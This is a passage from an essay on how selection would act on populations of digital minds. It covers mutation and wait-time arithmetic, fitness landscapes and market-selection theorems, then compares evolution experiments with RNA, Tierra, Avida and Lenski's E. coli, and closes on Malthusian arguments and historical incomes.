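Such a firm, however, can compare two versions of an em and keep the better one, which saves good variants that would otherwise be lost by chance while rare. But if an em's output typically varies by 10 per cent from one run to the next, the firm needs about 80,000 runs of each version to detect a difference of 0.1 per cent with reasonable confidence. That much testing would be impractical for an employer of humans, but a large employer of ems could perhaps do it in a week.

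Where variants do arise by chance, we can estimate how long a population waits for one that lasts. Let $U$ be the probability that a new copy carries a particular beneficial change. Then $NU$ such variants arise in each generation, and a fraction $2s$ of them survive, so the average wait is

$$\frac{1}{2NUs}$$

generations. With a million minds, a change that occurs once in a billion copies, and an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the wait is 500,000 generations, or nearly 1,400 years at one a day. The variant then takes about 7,600 generations to reach half of the population, less than the 13,800 calculated earlier because the few variants that survive have usually multiplied unusually fast at first. With a hundred billion minds, the wait shrinks to five days and the spread takes about 52 years. So large populations hardly have to wait for simple improvements. Error-free copying would change this,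 because it would bring $U$ close to zero for accidental changes.

### When an advantage depends on what others do

In the models so far, a type's advantage does not depend on how common the type is. If it does, the type can spread for a while and then stop.

Suppose that idle curiosity costs a mind $500 a year in wasted time but sometimes leads to discoveries it can sell, and that these are worth $2,000 a year to a mind with no curious rivals. If this income falls steadily as the share of curious minds rises, reaching zero when all minds are curious, it equals the cost when 75 per cent are curious. Below that share, curious minds earn more than the others and multiply, and above it they earn less. The population therefore settles at 75 per cent curious and stays there, however long selection goes on.

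Rarity protects a trait only if the trait itself becomes more advantageous as fewer individuals have it. If lawyers and engineers do different work, each profession can survive because its wage rises when its members are few. But a lawyer who does the same work without any curiosity can still displace a curious one. Variety between occupations therefore does little to preserve a trait that is found in all of them and puts its holders at a competitive disadvantage.

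A population may also cycle between types. For example, some ems might check their trading partners' work, some might save money by trusting their partners without checking, and others might cheat. When nearly everyone checks, cheating is unprofitable, so the trusting ems save money and spread. Cheats then spread by exploiting them. Once cheats are common, the ems that check do best again. With suitable payoffs, this cycle continues indefinitely, and each type has the advantage for part of it. The premise that fitter variants displace less fit ones holds at every moment, but no type disappears for good.

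Alexander's rats don't behave like this, because giving up art helps a rat no matter how many others have done so. Finding out which of these patterns fits friendship or humour would take evidence about their benefits and drawbacks. Humour is quite possibly most valuable where it is rare.

### Local peaks and long searches

A trait may also survive because no small change can remove it without doing harm. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a way to picture this. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes the modern version, in which each possible set of genes is a point, single mutations connect neighbouring points, and fitness is height. $L$ genes with two forms each give $2^L$ points. Selection moves a population uphill and can leave it stuck on a low peak when higher ones exist elsewhere.

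Bostrom suggests that a mathematics module may need a closely matching language module. Suppose a mind with both old modules has a fitness of 1. Replacing either module alone lowers its fitness to 0.95 because the two no longer fit together, while replacing both raises it to 1.05. A population that changes one module at a time keeps the old pair, even though the new pair is fitter.

The population would stay there for roughly 7,000 years on average if it had a hundred billion minds, daily generations, and one chance in a billion that a copy switches to a given new module. About 200 minds a day would acquire one of the two changes. Each such line would produce about 20 minds before dying out, so about 4,000 minds would have only one change at any time. One of their copies would acquire the missing change about once in 250,000 days, and about one such mind in ten would found a lasting line.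 If the improvement required three changes, and any one or two of them lowered fitness to 0.95, the average wait would be about a hundred billion years, several times the age of the universe.

Peaks like this are probably common in complicated systems. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* cites results showing that in certain random landscapes, the number of level points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It concludes that evolution will probably end on a local peak rather than the highest one, but warns that mathematicians have proved few results about complex landscapes in general. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* studies a model of microbes exposed to a drug, with ten possible mutations. At very low and very high doses, there is a single peak and evolution always finds it. At doses in between, there are many peaks. An uphill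 path leads from the original type to each of them, but the population often ends on a lower peak.

A population can leave a local peak in several ways. *How to Break Through the Ceiling of Scientific Progress?* recounts Wright's view that random drift could carry a small population down into a valley, and that migration between groups could also help. Recombination can jump over the valley by mixing the genes of two parents, and digital minds might do the same by exchanging parts.

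A higher mutation rate would also speed up the search, but selection doesn't reliably produce one. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* found that on rugged landscapes the mutation rate usually evolves to below the level that would serve the population best in the long run. Most mutations do immediate harm, and the rare beneficial ones come too late to protect the lines that mutate more. Similarly, computer scientists who let selection set the mutation rate in their own programs found that this worked on toy problems but gave disappointing results on complex ones.

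Fitness valleys are a weaker barrier to deliberate editing than to blind mutation, because an engineer who knows that two modules must change together can change both at once. But finding out which changes to combine may require a very long search.

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how the time needed to find a new biological function depends on $L$, here the length of the genetic sequence that has to adapt. They proved that on many fitness landscapes this time grows exponentially with $L$, even when selection favours movement towards the target from a broad region around it. Computer scientists regard problems whose solution time grows exponentially as intractable, unlike those whose solution time grows as a power of $L$.

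The time a blind search takes grows exponentially with the number of choices that must be right. Suppose a better design for a mind requires 100 yes-or-no choices to be right at once, and getting only some of them right brings no benefit. There are about $10^{30}$ combinations, so a hundred billion minds that each tried a new one every day would need up to $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ years to try them all. Twice as many minds could handle only one more choice in the same time. If the search instead took $L^2$ steps for $L$ choices, it would end after 10,000 trials.

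Life on Earth evolved eyes and brains, so not every useful design can be this hard to find. The result is also about finding new designs, while the pessimistic argument about digital minds is mostly about removing existing traits. If an editor can delete playfulness with one change and the mind still works, no long search is needed. Local peaks and hard searches protect a trait to the extent that the mind's useful abilities depend on it.

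### Selection by wealth

Digital minds could also compete by accumulating money, without copying themselves. Economists have discussed this kind of selection since about 1950, at first among firms. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, recount how critics objected that real managers lack the information to maximise profits. Economists in Chicago replied that managers didn't need to maximise profits deliberately, because firms that happened to act as if they were doing so would outgrow the rest. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that such a business "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". Armen Alchian had been more cautious in 1950, pointing out that under uncertainty it is unclear what maximising profit means, and that a firm's survival depends on its profits relative to its rivals'.

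The claim that markets move resources towards rational decision-makers later became known as the market selection hypothesis, and for decades nobody tested it in a formal model. Blume and Easley present a simple one. Several traders live forever. In each period either event A or event B happens, and traders can buy assets that pay out only if A happens or only if B does. Each saves a fixed fraction of its wealth and divides the savings between the two assets according to how likely it thinks each event is. If trader $i$ gives A a probability $\rho_i$ and trader $j$ gives it $\rho_j$, and both save equally, the ratio of $i$'s wealth to $j$'s changes by a factor of

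$$\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_j} \text{ if A happens, and } \frac{1-\rho_i}{1-\rho_j} \text{ if B happens.}$$

This is the selection ratio again, with chance added. Suppose the true probability of A is 50 per cent, and one trader believes this while the other believes it is 60 per cent. The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's falls by a sixth whenever A happens and rises by a quarter whenever B happens. Over time it grows by about 2 per cent a period. If the two start with equal wealth, the accurate trader will typically hold 99 per cent of their combined wealth after about 225 periods. If the other trader's estimate is 51 per cent, an error one tenth as large, this takes about 23,000 periods, roughly a hundred times as long.

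The general theorem covers both forecasting and saving. Let $\beta_i$ be trader $i$'s discount factor, the weight it puts on enjoyment in the next period relative to this one, and let $D_i$ measure how far its beliefs are from the truth (about 0.02 for the trader who says 60 per cent). Its survival index is then

$$\ln \beta_i - D_i$$

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning its consumption falls towards zero. Sandroni proved in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those who do survive. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley extended the result to every economy in which resources stay within fixed bounds and no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

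Patience can make up for poor judgement. A trader with a discount factor of 0.98 who wrongly puts the probability at 60 per cent will eventually displace a trader with a discount factor of 0.95 who has it exactly right.

The theorem's most interesting feature for the fate of human values may be that what the traders enjoy has no effect on who survives. A mind that spends its money on poetry has the same prospects as an equally patient and accurate mind that spends it on anything else. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents are at risk in this model only if they care more than their rivals about enjoying things now. An agent willing to put off most of its enjoyment could keep its wealth forever and still love poetry. But the model gives every trader a fixed income for life, and digital minds at subsistence would have to earn theirs, so they could still lose their jobs because of a taste for poetry.

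Some advantages grow much more slowly than the basic formula suggests. Suppose two traders both learn the truth from experience, but one has to estimate a single unknown number and the other has to estimate two. Blume and Easley show that the second trader, who learns more slowly, sees its relative wealth shrink toward zero roughly as one over the square root of time. At that rate, a 100-fold decline takes on the order of 10,000 periods, and a million-fold decline takes a trillion.

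When two traders' beliefs are equally accurate, there may never be a final winner. If the true probability of an event is 50 per cent, and one trader believes it is 40 per cent and the other 60, their errors are equally bad. Their relative wealth wanders at random, and over unlimited time each of them holds almost all the wealth infinitely often.

### Where the theorem fails

The result depends on complete markets, in which traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. Without such markets, someone with accurate beliefs may have no way to profit from a rival's mistakes. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two traders can buy only one asset. The asset doubles whatever they invest, but one trader always expects it to triple. The optimist therefore saves more and grows richer, while the accurate trader has no asset with which to bet against the optimist's mistake. The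 accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 2.5 per cent after nine periods. In a more complicated version of the example, adding the missing asset reverses the outcome and the optimist vanishes.

An em economy would probably not have complete markets either. For instance, an em would have trouble insuring against the invention of a cheaper kind of em, because the insurer would have to be solvent afterward.

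The assumption of bounded resources also matters. In a growing economy, survival also depends on how quickly a trader's enjoyment of extra consumption diminishes, and a bad forecaster can end up with nearly everything. That might help some poor forecasters while an em economy expands. But over the very long run, the assumption fits a Malthusian world better than today's, because a population that has used up its atoms and energy has stopped growing.

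Treating profit as fitness has a further problem, because maximising expected profit can lead to ruin. Suppose a trader can bet repeatedly on heads, at even odds, with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything each time raises its average wealth by 20 per cent a round, but a single tail ruins it. Staking 20 per cent of its wealth each time gives long-run growth of about 2 per cent a round. The traders that survive are those that follow the rule that maximises long-run growth, named after the engineer John Kelly. Blume and Easley report Dutta and Radner's related result that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends almost surely fails in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever.

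A group of gamblers can look successful for some time. If a hundred billion traders each bet everything on a separate coin flip every round, their combined wealth grows by about 20 per cent a round, because the few who keep winning become enormously rich. After about 50 rounds, there is probably no one left. DeLong and colleagues argued in 1991 that reckless traders could thrive as a group even though each trader's share of wealth falls. Blume and Easley object that this result comes from letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does. For any finite number of traders, the group's share eventually goes to zero.

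Their list of traders is fixed, but digital minds can copy themselves. A winner that divided its money among many copies, each betting on a separate coin, could keep the 20 per cent growth with little risk of losing everything. Copying therefore makes it safer to take risks that differ between copies. It doesn't reduce risks that all copies share, and identical minds tend to make identical choices.

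*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) presents a model based on shared risk. Its main example is a choice between two ferries, one better maintained than the other. Every rational passenger boards the better ferry, while passengers who make mistakes may board either. If the good ferry sinks on 1 per cent of crossings and the bad one on 2 per cent, each rational passenger is making the right choice. But there is a 63 per cent chance that the good ferry sinks at least once in 100 crossings, which would leave no rational passengers. Some of the others survive unless both ferries sink on the same crossing, which has only a 2 per cent chance of happening over the 100 crossings. (This assumes that the ferries sink independently and that survivors restore their numbers between crossings.) The paper concludes that the struggle for survival can favor those who make mistakes over those who make none.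 An economy made up of copies of a few hundred people would be unusually exposed to this kind of loss.

Even without such a disaster, a market may not settle on one winner. According to *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous*, an investment rule that does best at one set of prices may do worse at another. As more wealth is invested by the rule, the resulting purchases move prices and can remove its advantage, much as curiosity stops being an advantage once most minds are curious.

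### How slowly markets select

The theorems describe a limit that a market may take a very long time to approach. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors with mistaken beliefs about how fast the economy grows. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones vanish in the limit, but with realistic numbers Yan found the process "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay badly wrong can come to dominate the market. *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong, 2013), a review of this research, reports that in calibrations by Yan and others the decline can take more than 100 years. Xiong adds that new investors keep entering the market, so selection among the old ones may never matter much to prices.

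Earlier models with a single asset found that investors who misjudge returns suffer only modest losses. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) finds much larger losses when there are many assets to misjudge, because the small losses from each mistake add up. In its model, an investor who gets expected returns wrong by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of his wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 11 per cent a year.

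How quickly a trader with wrong beliefs loses out also depends on its rivals. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares traders by their regret, which is the total shortfall between a trader's results and those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A trader whose beliefs exclude the truth accumulates regret at a steady rate, and vanishes when competing with any trader whose regret grows more slowly than time. If its beliefs are off by a small amount $\epsilon$, it loses about $\epsilon^2$ per period, so it lasts for about $1/\epsilon^2$ periods against a rival that knows the truth. Against a rival that is still learning, and whose regret grows as the square root of time, the bound on how long it lasts is of order $1/\epsilon^4$ periods. For an error of 1 per cent, these formulas give 10,000 and 100 million periods respectively.

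A hundred years is a long time for human investors, who retire and die before market selection has much effect on them. Digital minds could wait longer and might trade far more often. But thinking a thousand times faster would not by itself make market selection a thousand times faster, because wealth moves from bad forecasters to good ones only when bets pay out, and a bet on next year's harvest takes a year however fast the bettors think. Bets on the price of computing, though, might pay out every second.

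## Experiments with evolving microbes and programs

Nobody can yet measure the advantages of a digital mind's traits, but biologists and computer scientists have experimented on simpler replicators. They let molecules, programs and bacteria copy themselves for many generations and recorded which parts disappeared. None of these replicators has a mind, so the results apply to digital minds only by analogy. But the experiments do test the general claims that selection removes whatever doesn't help with copying and that it continues even when the surroundings stay the same.

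### RNA with nothing to do but multiply

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are a single strand of RNA, which carries instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the strand. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to this RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They put it in a test tube with raw materials and ready-made replicase, and after 20 minutes they moved 8 per cent of the liquid to a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, gradually cutting the interval to 5 minutes to favour the molecules that finished copying first.

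After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could make a working virus. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83 per cent of its length. The shortened RNA used raw material 2.6 times as fast as the original. Each copy needed only 17 per cent as much material, so the number of copies grew about 15 times as fast.

People often exaggerate this result. *Viruses and Evolution*, for instance, says the RNA shrank from 4,217 units to 218 in 74 generations. But a loss of 83 per cent would leave several hundred units, and 74 is the number of transfers, not generations. To recover from each 8 per cent sample, the RNA must double between three and four times per tube, so the experiment covered perhaps 270 doublings.

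In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala expects the same process in people. Fish in dark caves lose their sight over generations because eyes use energy and bring no benefit there. Human minds are separate, do their own thinking and can't rewrite their own desires. Sotala thinks technology will remove the conditions that keep them that way, and that people who discard traits they no longer need will outcompete everyone else.

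The experiment most resembles Bostrom's story of the mindless outsourcers. The RNA could lose its replicase gene because the researchers supplied replicase, much as an em could delete its own arithmetic if it could rent a module. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. Mills and colleagues note that random fragments of the viral RNA can't complete a round of copying.

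The results also change when a chemical hinders copying or when the RNA must encode part of the enzyme that copies it. Spiegelman's group repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, which hinders copying. After 25 rounds the RNA had acquired three small mutations and resisted the chemical better. *Structural transition of replicable RNAs during in vitro evolution with Qβ replicase* describes a later experiment with RNA that had to keep the gene for the working part of its own replicase, the copying enzyme. Over 32 rounds, RNAs that replicated better repeatedly arose and took over. The main lineage changed by one or two mutations at a time, 11 kinds in all.

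So selection removed the functions that the surroundings performed for free, and kept those that the RNA had to perform for itself.

### Programs competing for processor time

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer for self-copying programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), he describes starting it with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Tierra gave each program a slice of processor time in turn and occasionally flipped a random bit. Once its 60,000-instruction memory was 80 per cent full, it began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that made the most errors.

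Ray measured time in instructions executed. About 375 programs fit in memory at first, and each needed about 800 instructions to copy itself, so a generation took about 300,000 instructions in total.

In one set of runs, every program got an equal slice of processor time whatever its length, which let short programs copy themselves sooner. In a longer paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that the most successful line shrank from 80 instructions to 22 and came to need 146 processor steps per copy instead of 839. This could happen within 300 million instructions, or about a thousand generations at the original speed. Other runs that differed only in their random numbers stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions however long they continued, apparently because they had reached local optima.

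Ray's result looks like Spiegelman's in software, but it depended on how he allotted computing time. When he gave each program time in proportion to its length, so that length was neither an advantage nor a disadvantage, the programs stayed at around 80 instructions for 600 to 4,700 generations. Then, within a few generations, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. When he favoured long programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. An em that pays rent for all the hardware it uses is closer to Ray's original arrangement, in which every dispensable part was a disadvantage.

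Another limit, raised in a reader's comment under Sotala's essay, is that Tierra's programs only reproduced, so no value could be lost when they shrank. The experiment shows how quickly selection can remove surplus code, but the original program had nothing like friendship that might have proved useful.

Tierra also produced an arms race that Ray hadn't programmed. Changing one bit could make a program wrongly measure its length as 45 instructions and leave its copying routine out of its offspring. These offspring were parasites, which could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine. Other types then evolved that resisted or exploited the parasites.

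| Type | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | Ran its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Ran its own routine, and the 45-instruction parasite died out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Could live alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Captured the processor of any parasite that used its routine |
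| Social type | 61 | Could copy itself only next to a similar program |
| Cheat | 27 | Sat between social programs and captured their processors |

The original hosts and parasites didn't eliminate each other. When hosts grew scarce, most parasites died because they found no copying routine within reach, and the hosts then recovered.

Parasites could even preserve variety. Ray filled the memory with hosts of 20 different lengths, turned mutation off, and let them compete for 30 million instructions. Only the eight shortest kinds survived. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. This single comparison shows only that the effect can occur. Something similar might happen among digital minds if fraudsters learned to exploit whichever type of mind was most common, because rarer types would then have an advantage. But that would protect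 any rare type, including one that did only dull work and felt no joy.

Ray saw two communities die out after their programs grew so long that mutations probably spoiled nearly every copy. Selection had favoured longer programs until they could no longer reproduce. Digital minds that check each copy against the original would avoid this problem, but they could still come to depend on something else that fails.

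### A complex function that evolved in 23 runs out of 50

Avida is a later system in which programs can earn extra processor time by doing useful work. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how selection builds a complicated ability. Each run held 3,600 programs, began with identical copies of a 50-instruction program that was mostly blank filler (35 instructions), and lasted about 15,900 generations, counted at the starting program's speed. The programs received pairs of binary numbers and earned a reward for correctly performing any of nine logical operations on them. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree, multiplied it by 32.

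Programs able to perform EQU evolved in 23 of 50 runs. None evolved in the other 27, which had the same starting program, rules and rewards. In 50 further runs, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though these populations produced nearly twice as many different programs. Removing the reward for one or two simpler operations made little difference, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 runs. Populations needed rewards for some simpler operations to evolve EQU, but no particular one was essential.

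Some of the steps were harmful when they happened. In one run that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, a change destroyed a simpler ability and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this version. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, luckily before selection could eliminate the harmed programs. When the researchers reversed the harmful change, EQU disappeared.

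The first program in that run to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the ability. Even so, EQU lasted to the end of the experiment, because programs that lost it ran far more slowly and died out. A complicated, easily broken trait can therefore survive thousands of generations of selection, provided that it keeps helping its carriers reproduce.

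This supports part of Hanson's defence of human psychology, since competition maintained a complex ability whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. But the researchers had chosen to reward EQU. Of the 23 mutations that first produced it, 20 would have been harmful without the reward, because they damaged other abilities or slowed copying. Curiosity might persist like EQU or disappear like the genes that Spiegelman's RNA lost, depending on what an economy of digital minds would pay for, and Avida provides no evidence about that.

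In a later version of Avida, parasites could infect a host by performing one of the logical operations that the host performed to take in resources. They then took part of the host's processor time. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* concludes that this conflict produced more complex abilities. A population under attack may benefit from keeping or developing abilities that it would not need for routine work, so an economy with rivals and thieves might preserve more of a mind than Spiegelman's tube preserved of its RNA.

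### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest experiment of this kind began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. As Zimmer (2013) describes, the bacteria live on a starvation diet, and every morning researchers move 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask. The sample must grow a hundredfold to regain the population's former size, so the bacteria go through between six and seven generations a day. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze some bacteria from each flask, which they can thaw later.

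Because the food, temperature and routine stay the same, one might expect the bacteria to become as well adapted as they can and then stop changing. Wiser and colleagues tested this in 2013 by comparing two mathematical descriptions of the first 50,000 generations. Let $w$ be fitness, measured by growing evolved bacteria in competition with the ancestor, whose own fitness is 1, and let $t$ be the number of generations. The two descriptions can be written as

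$$w = 1+\frac{ct}{t+d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w=(1+bt)^a$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Under both, improvement slows down. The first approaches a ceiling of $1+c$. The second, a power law, has no ceiling.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that the power law fitted much better. It also predicted later fitness accurately when fitted to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations.

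With illustrative values of $a=0.1$ and $b=0.005$, such a curve gives a fitness of about 1.27 after 2,000 generations, 1.74 after 50,000 and 2.75 after 5 million. In the long run, each hundredfold increase in time multiplies fitness by only about 1.6. At the experiment's pace, reaching a fitness of 10 would take around 800 million years. A bacterium presumably can't divide at unlimited speed, so the law must eventually fail, but there was no sign of where in the first 50,000 generations.

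*What is adaptation by natural selection?* gives two reasons why the gains slow down. A beneficial mutation helps a well-adapted bacterium less than a poorly adapted one. Also, lines with different beneficial mutations often compete in the same flask, and many of these mutations disappear because a rival line has a better one. This competition would also slow selection among digital minds, unless they could combine improvements from different lines, for example by exchanging modules.

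The experiment is still running. *The Long-Term Evolution Experiment continues to reveal how chance and adaptations intertwine* (Michigan State University, 2025) reports that Lenski took it through 75,000 generations. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that it then ran for another 7,000 generations in Texas before returning to Michigan. A population of digital minds with one generation a day would take about 225 years to reach 82,000 generations.

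This is the best experimental evidence that a population need not stop changing when its surroundings do. The number of bacteria in the flasks returns to roughly the same level every day, but the bacteria keep changing. Similarly, incomes could stay at subsistence while digital minds changed.

Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* reports that selection also removed some of the bacteria's genes altogether and heavily altered a few, often those that control many others. But most of the bacterium's machinery remained. A bacterium in a flask still has to feed, build its own proteins and survive until the next morning, so it can lose far less than RNA in a tube where the enzyme is supplied.

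### Rare luck and more than one winner

The liquid in the flasks contains a second possible food, citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations made much use of it. National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old* recounts that in 2003 the researchers noticed that the bacteria in one flask had begun to live on citrate and had grown far more numerous.

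Eating citrate would have been an advantage in all twelve flasks. If it required a single very unlikely mutation, the other populations might not have had it yet. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this by thawing earlier samples from the flask where the ability had evolved and letting them evolve again. Some descendants of later samples evolved the ability again, but no descendants of the earliest samples did. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) explains the conclusion that the ability depended on earlier genetic accidents, which may have been neutral when they occurred. Two populations could therefore look equally fit while only one had a realistic chance of evolving the ability.

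This result is consistent with the claim that every advantageous trait eventually spreads, since the same trait might evolve in the other flasks in a million generations. But the result weakens any forecast about a particular time, because for tens of thousands of generations nobody could have predicted from the bacteria's fitness which flask would change or when.

More than one type of bacteria can also persist in the same flask. Lenski had expected such a simple environment to leave little room for variety, and he writes in *What We've Learned about Evolution from the LTEE Number 4* that the bacteria have "proven me wrong". In one flask, two lineages have coexisted for thousands of generations. One grows faster on the sugar that the researchers provide, and the other does better on the first lineage's waste, a food source that nobody designed into the experiment. Each lineage gains an advantage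 when it becomes rare, so neither eliminates the other.

Digital minds would have far more ways to specialise than bacteria in a flask, and they would probably create new ones for each other, so it would be surprising if a single type of mind replaced all others. Yet both lineages in the flask kept adapting.

### Foresight, rules and editing

None of these populations could anticipate what it was about to lose, agree on a law to prevent it, or edit itself. Digital minds might do all three, and the experiments suggest that editing, at least, would greatly change the pace of evolution. In Avida, 27 populations failed to find EQU in about 15,900 generations, while the researchers wrote a 19-instruction program for it by hand.

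The populations had no laws of their own, but the researchers set rules for them, and changing those rules changed what evolved. Ray's programs shrank to 22 instructions under one method of allocating processor time and grew past 23,000 under another. This shows that an authority that sets the terms of competition can redirect selection without stopping it. However, Ray had complete control over a simulation small enough to run on a laptop, and his programs could not lobby him or move to another computer.

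Digital minds could also keep copies of their earlier selves, as Lenski's laboratory keeps frozen bacteria. Contamination has several times forced researchers to restart a flask from an older sample. As a result, one population is 2,500 generations behind the others, according to *80,000 Generations*, a post by the Barrick Lab. Such an archive can restore a lost type but can't make it competitive. When the researchers thaw the 1988 ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants, the descendants outgrow it.

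## Economic models and the historical record of subsistence incomes

The bacteria in Lenski's flasks return to the same numbers every day because researchers feed them the same amount of sugar. Nobody fixes a human economy's resources in this way, and average income has risen for two centuries. Hanson and Bostrom both expect population to catch up with resources again. For that to happen, growth in resources has to slow, and some group has to keep multiplying afterwards. The slowdown follows mostly from arithmetic, but the continued multiplying is a claim about behaviour, and nearly all the evidence on it comes from humans.

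### How soon growth has to slow

Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* argues that income can't keep doubling every century for a million years in a galaxy of some $10^{70}$ atoms. The limit would come far sooner, because income that doubles every century grows by a factor of $10^{70}$ in about 23,000 years. At 2 per cent a year, it would grow that much in about 8,100 years.

The number of atoms limits income only if there is a limit to the value people can get from each one. In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Wei Dai points out that Hanson once wrote that he knew of no law setting such a limit. Hanson replied that he can't prove every possible physics has one, but he can estimate it from the physics we know. The exact limit matters less than it may seem, because getting a trillion times more value from each atom would allow income to double only 40 more times, which would take 4,000 years at Hanson's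 rate.

Settling space doesn't help for long either. Suppose a civilisation expands in all directions at close to the speed of light, through matter that is spread evenly. After $t$ years it controls a sphere whose volume is proportional to $t^3$, and it gains new matter at a rate proportional to $t^2$, the figure Bostrom gives. Its total resources $R$ therefore grow each year by the fraction

$$\frac{1}{R}\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

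After 300 years of expansion, the available matter grows by 1 per cent a year. The rate falls to 0.1 per cent after 3,000 years and to one part in a million after three million years. Any population that keeps growing faster than this has less matter per head every year.

### Why prosperity might be temporary

Slower growth in resources makes people poorer only if the population keeps growing, and the human population may not. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that population scientists expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of today's children. If couples averaged 1.5 children, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before.

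Bostrom calls low birth rates an evolutionary disequilibrium, because selection has not yet adapted human desires to contraception. He cites figures showing that university-educated women have 35 per cent fewer children than women with less than seven years of schooling, and that Roman Catholic women have about 20 per cent more than women of other religions. If children inherit whatever causes these differences, the population will change. Among digital minds it could change much sooner, since a few that wanted many copies could quickly outnumber the rest.

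Hanson calls our era the "dreamtime", after the Aboriginal idea of an age that set the values and laws for everything that came later. He thinks wealth protects people today from the consequences of holding false beliefs and pursuing goals that don't help them reproduce. He expects our distant descendants to lack that protection and to live near subsistence in a scattered, slow-growing world. He also expects their behaviour to suit their circumstances well, and thinks they will be "basically happy".

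He also expects this later age to be stable, since by then nearly everything worth discovering will be widely known. That claim concerns minds as well as incomes and is more doubtful. Lenski's bacteria were still adapting after 50,000 generations in unchanging conditions, though more and more slowly. Running out of discoveries would end one source of change, but minds could still adapt to one another.

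A reader of Hanson's essay objected that whoever is in charge will probably restrict reproduction where it causes trouble, and leave it alone mainly where people don't much want to reproduce. The universe would then contain some crowded, poor regions and some comfortable ones. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone will be poor, but Hanson claims only that most of our descendants will be, and most of them would live in the crowded regions.

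### Were incomes flat before industry?

If Malthus was right, better technology before the Industrial Revolution should have raised population but not income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries whose land productivity and technology differed for reasons outside their economies. Better land and technology were associated with denser populations but, by the year 1500, not with higher income per person, at least in the available estimates.

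Those estimates, from the economic historian Angus Maddison, are weak. Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, warns that Maddison may have filled gaps by assuming flat incomes. Later researchers found that income per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700, and nearly tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500. Incomes in Italy and Spain stagnated or declined.

Even so, Wu accepts that incomes were stagnant over the very long run, and arithmetic supports him. England's doubling works out at 0.16 per cent a year. If that rate had held for the 10,000 years before industrialisation, people would have become about ten million times richer. Growth like England's must therefore have been rare, or something must have kept reversing it. Wu notes that European incomes didn't recover from the fall of Rome until about the start of the Industrial Revolution.

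But flat incomes needn't be subsistence incomes. Levine and Modica (2012), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, complain that some economic historians now define subsistence as whatever income keeps a population steady, which makes it almost true by definition that people lived at subsistence. Historians also tend to measure the incomes of the poor. French peasants may have had very little, but the French king took enough from them to fund one war after another.

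Populations also didn't always grow to fill the land. In the discussion under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, one commenter noted that medieval Europe took centuries to regain its Roman population despite plenty of empty land. Another, more sympathetic to Malthus, said Tuscany was a serious problem for the theory because it didn't regain its 1350 population peak until 1850. One suggested explanation is that raiders made empty land too dangerous to farm. If so, security was the scarce resource, and a population can stay well below what its land could feed as long as it lacks security.

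### Bread and flowers

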